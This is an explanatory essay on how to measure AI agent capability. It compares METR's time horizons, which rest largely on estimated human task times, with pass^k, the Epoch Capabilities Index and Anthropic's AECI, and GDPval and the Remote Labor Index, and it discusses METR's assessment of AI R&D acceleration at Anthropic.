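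METR has sometimes evaluated the newest models without a task suite that can measure them. For its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. A speedrun has an advantage over a pass-or-fail task because a better agent can keep improving its time after beating every human. But METR can't tell from one task how good a model is at anything else, and it could not check Anthropic's information the way it can check a test result.

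Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 on 20 November and wrote in the title of their update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the length of task the best models can complete is still doubling, now about every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that the human times in the new suite, on which GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is based, are mostly estimates.

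### A horizon made of estimates

METR already uses expert estimates of how long some tasks take, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29 percent. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, so they hardly affect the result for GPT-4, which has a horizon of four minutes, but they determine the result for an agent with a horizon of a week.

METR has a practical reason to use them. Collecting three successful attempts at each of 50 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, would take 6,000 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. That is more than twice what the whole original suite needed. Each person would also have to spend a full work week on one task.

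The horizon is calculated the same way whether task times are measured or estimated, but the possible errors differ. A two-hour horizon on the original suite rests largely on measured times, and it can be wrong because METR timed too few people or the wrong ones. A week-long horizon on TH2 rests largely on estimates, so it can also be wrong because nobody involved has a good sense of how long such a job takes. Adding more tasks doesn't help if the same people misjudge all of them in the same direction.

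METR found that estimates of how long a task takes a person are usually within a factor of four of the actual time. But it could check this only for tasks that a human baseliner completed, so the finding is weak evidence about jobs that take a week. Estimates have also distorted a trend before, by making the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified misleadingly short.

METR could check its estimates without timing every task by picking a few long tasks at random, having one person complete each, and comparing the times with the estimates. Given METR's figures for the size of the errors, timing three tasks would typically show the average bias to within a factor of about 2.1, ten to within 1.5, and 40 to within 1.2. Ten week-long tasks would take 400 hours if everyone finished. The check would show whether "a work week" means about 40 hours or about 15, though it wouldn't correct the estimate for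 any particular task.

Without such a check, TH2 can still rank agents, because whether GPT-6 Astra passes more of its tasks than an older model doesn't depend on the time estimates. Growth measured on TH2 alone is also fairly reliable if the estimates are off by about the same factor at every task length. But the estimates are one more reason not to compare TH2 horizons with those from older suites. The relation between human time and difficulty may also change for longer tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian warned. With estimated times, such a change would be hard to distinguish from bias in the estimates.

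### What a week-long task leaves out

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, the tasks themselves would be a problem. A program can grade a week of work only if somebody specifies in advance what counts as success. That is easy for a bug fix and harder for a research project, where much of the work is deciding what to do and feedback may take months. As tasks get longer, the ones a program can grade probably become less typical of the work people do over that length of time.

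METR uses judgement tasks to try to cover some of the rest. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is clear progress, even though METR's employees judged none of the designs useful. But the result is a verbal grade on a handful of tasks, with no obvious way to convert it into hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish.

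Cotra has a more basic doubt about horizons of several weeks, which is that many month-long software projects are really collections of shorter tasks. A simple browser game might take a day, and if people split up the work, the parts keep affecting one another. A month's work usually divides quite well, and may even go better with a written plan and separate assignments. On this view, very few year-long projects are single tasks in the way that an hour-long bug fix is.

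If every large project could be split into shorter tasks, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some copies would divide up the work, others would do the parts, and good records would replace the memory of a single worker. The horizon would then stop limiting what agents can do long before METR had tasks to measure it. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. It might still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Agents with measured horizons of about 12 hours had already written a C compiler and ported a large game, though imperfectly. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, but they came with unusually precise specifications.

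One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested rating long tasks by the calendar time that a large team would need. For example, two projects might each take one person a year. A team of 20 could finish the first in a month but would need ten months for the second, because each step depends on the one before it. The second project would then be rated as ten times as long as the first, even though both take the same amount of time for one person.

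Progress has become hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The horizon of a work week reported in November lies between the two forecasts, and the uncertainty in the human times alone is large enough that either could still be right.

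## Should another summary number be used?

TH1.1's tasks are now too easy to measure the best agents well, and human times in TH2 are mostly estimates, so another number might now measure agent capability better than the time horizon. Candidates range from the share of tasks an agent passes to indexes that combine dozens of benchmarks. They differ in their units, when they saturate, whether they require timing people on tasks, what a one-unit increase means and what work they cover.

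The horizon itself leaves out the slope, which can matter a great deal to a user.

### Two agents with the same horizon

Suppose agents A and B both have a horizon of two hours, but A's success curve has a slope of 0.6 and B's has a slope of 1.2. Their 80 percent horizons are

$$120 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6} \approx 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 120 \times (1/4)^{1/1.2} \approx 38 \text{ minutes}$$

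The table gives their chances of success at other lengths.

| Human time | Agent A (slope 0.6) | Agent B (slope 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 87% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 30 hours | 16% | 4% |

B is better for short tasks that nobody will check, because A fails about six times as often on five-minute tasks. For day-long jobs whose results are quick to check, A is better because it would finish about 30 out of 100 eight-hour jobs, compared with about 16 for B.

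METR publishes the 80 percent horizon next to the 50 percent one, which largely solves this problem because the ratio of the two gives the slope. But published differences between real agents' slopes may be mostly noise.

### The plain success rate

The simplest alternative is the fraction of runs that pass. Calculating it doesn't require timing people on the tasks or fitting a curve. When reported to the public, it has the usual drawbacks of a benchmark percentage.

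The average score also depends on the mix of tasks. On a suite with equal numbers of tasks at the five lengths in the table, A and B both score about 50 percent. Without the two longest groups, B leads by 77 percent to 69. Without the two shortest groups, A leads by 32 percent to 23. Both agents have a two-hour horizon on all three suites, as long as their results follow the curves. The horizon adjusts for the lengths of the tasks in the suite, which is a separate advantage from hours being easy to understand.

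A company testing agents on its own work doesn't need that adjustment, because it knows what the tasks are and their mix is the one it cares about. If an agent passes 60 of 100 unrelated tasks from last month's work, the company can expect it to pass roughly 50 to 70 percent of similar tasks next month, and a time horizon would add little to that estimate.

### Success on every run

A user who relies on an agent for the same job every day wants to know whether it will succeed every time. A stricter measure therefore counts a task as solved only if the agent passes all of $k$ runs. Evaluators call it pass^k. (Here $k$ is the number of runs, not the shape of the hazard.)

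METR runs each task several times, so its data can already be used to estimate the chance that an agent succeeds four times out of four. Suppose an agent passes five of its six runs at a task, a success rate of 83 percent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and five of those picks contain only successes, so the estimated chance is a third. For an agent that passes three of the six runs, the estimate is zero.

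Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50 percent horizon by a factor of only about 2.3. A two-hour horizon would fall to a little over 50 minutes. If horizons double every four months, they grow enough to offset this reduction in about five months.

The reduction is small because repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same result, so one success is fairly good evidence that an agent can do the task again. If an agent had an independent 50 percent chance on each run of a task at its horizon length, it would follow a first success with three more one time in eight. With GPT-5's slope and the average reduction that Merlet Echavarría found, Zhao's formulas put that chance at about two thirds.

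Zhao's model also gives a rule for other numbers of runs:

$$h_k = \frac{h}{k^{\theta}}$$

Here $h$ is the ordinary horizon, $h_k$ is the horizon for $k$ successes out of $k$, and $\theta$ is about 0.61 if the reduction for four runs is 2.33. Requiring ten successes in a row would shorten the horizon about fourfold, and requiring 100 would shorten it about 17-fold. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have an even chance of passing a typical seven-minute task 100 times in a row. The result for 100 is only a rough guide, because 100 runs is far more than METR's six or eight per task.

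All-of-$k$ success has the same coverage as the suite it uses, and it saturates later than the plain success rate because 100 percent is harder to reach. It needs human completion times only when expressed as a horizon. Its weakness is that it measures consistency only on repeated attempts at the same task. The 80 percent horizon is more useful to a company that gives an agent a different job each day, because it takes unusually hard tasks into account.

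### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the main alternative to the horizon as a measure of overall progress. It uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed with researchers from Google DeepMind (*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, 2025). The method addresses saturation by putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale.

The method gives each AI model one number for capability, $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $a$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

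$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This has the same form as the two-parameter model for exam questions, but with a whole benchmark in place of each question. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the published scores.

Two models can get comparable numbers without ever taking the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1 and the difficulty of an easy benchmark is set at 0:

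| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

The middle model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scores 73 percent on the hard benchmark, which puts it one unit above the difficulty, so its capability is 4. It is four units ahead of the old model, and the formula predicts that it would score 98 percent on the easy benchmark.

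Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks in this way to estimate the capabilities of about 200 models. They used scores that Epoch AI had already collected, so they didn't need to time people or run new tests. The ranking looked plausible, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top in November 2025.

The method can give misleading results when developers train models specially for a benchmark. In the example, such training might have raised the middle model's score on the hard benchmark from 27 percent to 50. The hard benchmark would then seem one unit easier, and the new model one unit less capable, although the new model had not changed. A single distorted score matters much less when there are many models and benchmarks, but training aimed at benchmarks is common. Ho and colleagues list it as a limitation, along with how much benchmarks differ from real work and differences in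 how testers run the models.

The index can also saturate to some extent. A model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 percent and one five units above scores 99.3 percent, a difference that a few errors in the answer key could hide. Only benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered can distinguish between those models. Epoch AI can extend the scale if someone builds harder benchmarks, and adding them is much cheaper than timing people on week-long tasks.

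Like other ability scores from item response theory, the ECI has no natural unit, and its designers can put the zero anywhere. Epoch AI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. A reader can't interpret that score without knowing other models' scores. A one-point increase raises a model's log-odds on each benchmark by an amount that depends on that benchmark's slope. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the ECI can combine many more tests because it is not tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes the result harder to interpret.

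The index is better suited than the time horizon to questions about the pace of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it reliably revealed a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. A horizon with an interval from half to twice the estimate would need longer, since that interval spans about eight months of progress at recent rates. All models share part of the uncertainty in horizons, which shortens the wait somewhat. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as scores come in. According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models.

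Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The two percentages would be the same if the logarithm of the horizon were an exact linear function of the ECI score. The choice of measure can therefore affect an estimate of acceleration even when both measures rank models in much the same order.

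### The index in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR itself used a capabilities index for one of its most important findings of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

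The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistician who has consulted for both METR and Epoch AI, explains that AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic first published AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. AECI points are not interchangeable with points on Epoch AI's ECI.

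Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's progress were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Horizons would have been poorly suited to showing whether the most capable models were improving faster, because the task suite can't measure those models reliably. The period in question began just before Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours, and horizons soon passed 16 hours, the point at which TH1.1 becomes unreliable. By the statistician's conversion from AECI, Claude Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours, ten hours longer than the longest task in the suite. In June, METR (2026) ran that model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's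 hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what it could do.

Anthropic also had benchmark scores for models it had not released, and a change of pace is easier to see with more models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

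The index also has problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

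The shape of the trend is debatable too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't inspect the internal benchmarks to see which tasks drove the scores. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic also cut the number of evaluations from 25 for earlier launches to 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, and that all the older scores shifted slightly.

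"Twice as fast" is also hard to interpret on a scale with no natural unit. According to dprkay, recent growth on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so a gap of 1.6 points corresponds to about three weeks of progress. Dividing that rate by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. But the recent 29 points represent about twice as much progress as the earlier 15 only if every point is the same size. Lewis's objection to log-odds applies fully here, and there are no human times to check against.

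A modest error in the index can produce a large error in the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled overall progress, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, since computing power also contributes. In Cotra's simple model, the speedup in researchers' work is the square of the speedup in algorithms, so it would be four to nine times, and perhaps ten times once new ideas become harder to find.

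AECI can be converted into hours to give it a unit, but there is little evidence that the conversion is accurate. The statistician found that AECI predicted the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizons with an $R^2$ above 0.99. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that both rise steadily over the years will match closely. The conversion also had to go beyond the range where METR could measure horizons, so nobody could test its most interesting predictions.

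The figures for late 2026 give some reason to doubt that time horizons still move in step with the index. Horizons doubled about every four months in the years before the speed-up. If the two still moved together, a speed-up of 1.4 across all companies would mean a doubling about every three months, and Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9 would mean one about every two. Faisal's report on TH2 gives 3.6 months. This is not a contradiction, because the periods and models may not match and the factor of 1.9 depends partly on unreleased models. Even so, converting an index score into hours and quoting the result as a time horizon is not justified by these data.

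The assessment also drew on evidence other than AECI. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR may have had better grounds for its conclusion than the index provides, but the public cannot judge them. METR's November update on capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, also does not rely on horizons alone. It includes diagnostics for the time horizon and an appendix on modelling a quantity labelled MCI.

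### Measures tied to paid work

Neither hours nor index points show whether an agent's work is good enough to pay for. OpenAI's GDPval addresses this by asking experts to compare a model's work on a professional task with a human professional's, without telling them which is which. The preference rate is the share of comparisons the model wins.

At 50 percent, the experts prefer the model's work as often as the professional's. This measure is easier to understand than an index score, and it requires finished human work instead of timed attempts. It also requires a rule for ties. If experts prefer the model's work 40 percent of the time, prefer the professional's 45 percent of the time and call the rest equal, the reported score could be 40 or 55 percent, depending on whether a tie counts as a success.

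The preference rate also treats all losses alike. A report that is slightly less polished than the professional's counts the same as one with an invented figure that loses the client a contract. An employer would want to know how bad the worst work is as well as how often the model wins.

The Remote Labor Index is a more demanding test that gives agents freelance projects of the kind clients pay for online and measures the share they complete to an acceptable standard. Each percentage point represents one more completed project per hundred. Money would be another natural unit, and could give a very different result. An agent that completes nine projects worth 100 dollars each but fails one worth 5,000 dollars has completed 90 percent of the projects but earned only about 15 percent of the money.

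People with relevant knowledge have to judge this kind of work, so these tests cost more to run than those a program can score. Early models would also score close to zero on whole projects, so the tests are poorly suited to measuring a trend since 2019. But they address the questions people ask about jobs much more directly.

The highest score on a broad index doesn't guarantee acceptable work in a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI. The test covers only one research organisation's work and standard, and a model that falls short of that standard can still be useful there.

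### Matching the number to the question

| Measure | Unit | Needs timed people? | When it saturates | One step up | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | minutes of human work | yes, or estimates | near the length of the longest tasks | each doubling multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 | software tasks a program can score |
| Plain success rate | share of runs | no | near 100% | one more success per 100 runs | whatever is in the test |
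| All-of-$k$ success | share of tasks | only to give a horizon | near 100%, but later | one more task per 100 passed every time | tasks an agent can repeat |
| ECI | points with no natural meaning | no | when nobody adds harder benchmarks | higher log-odds on every benchmark | about 40 benchmarks in 2025 |
| GDPval preference rate | share of comparisons | no, but needs human work to compare | near 100% | one more win per 100 comparisons | pieces of professional work |
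| Remote Labor Index | share of projects | no | near 100% | one more finished project per 100 | online freelance projects |

The best guide to whether a company should use an agent on a familiar kind of job is the agent's success rate on the company's own past tasks. If the agent will repeat the job unattended, all-of-$k$ success is better, with a larger $k$ when a failure would be more serious. Someone choosing between two new models for general use can start with the ECI, because it draws on the widest range of tests, and then try both models on real work.

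An index is also better for detecting a change in the pace of AI progress, as long as it includes several models from before and after the change and outsiders can see which benchmarks went into it. AECI meets only the first condition. For claims about employment, a government or a union should prefer tests on paid work, regardless of how time horizons are changing.

Of these measures, only the horizon estimates how large a project an agent can carry out, which METR needs to know to judge whether an agent could do weeks of AI research alone. METR would have to convert an ECI score into human time to make that judgment, and couldn't make it from a preference rate on short pieces of work. The horizon can be used this way only for work like METR's tasks and within the range of task lengths in the suite.

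Even there, METR can report more than one number. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons together with plots of agents' success at each task length. Success rates on tasks of 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours would be enough for a user to choose between agents A and B, and METR can read these rates off the curves it already fits.
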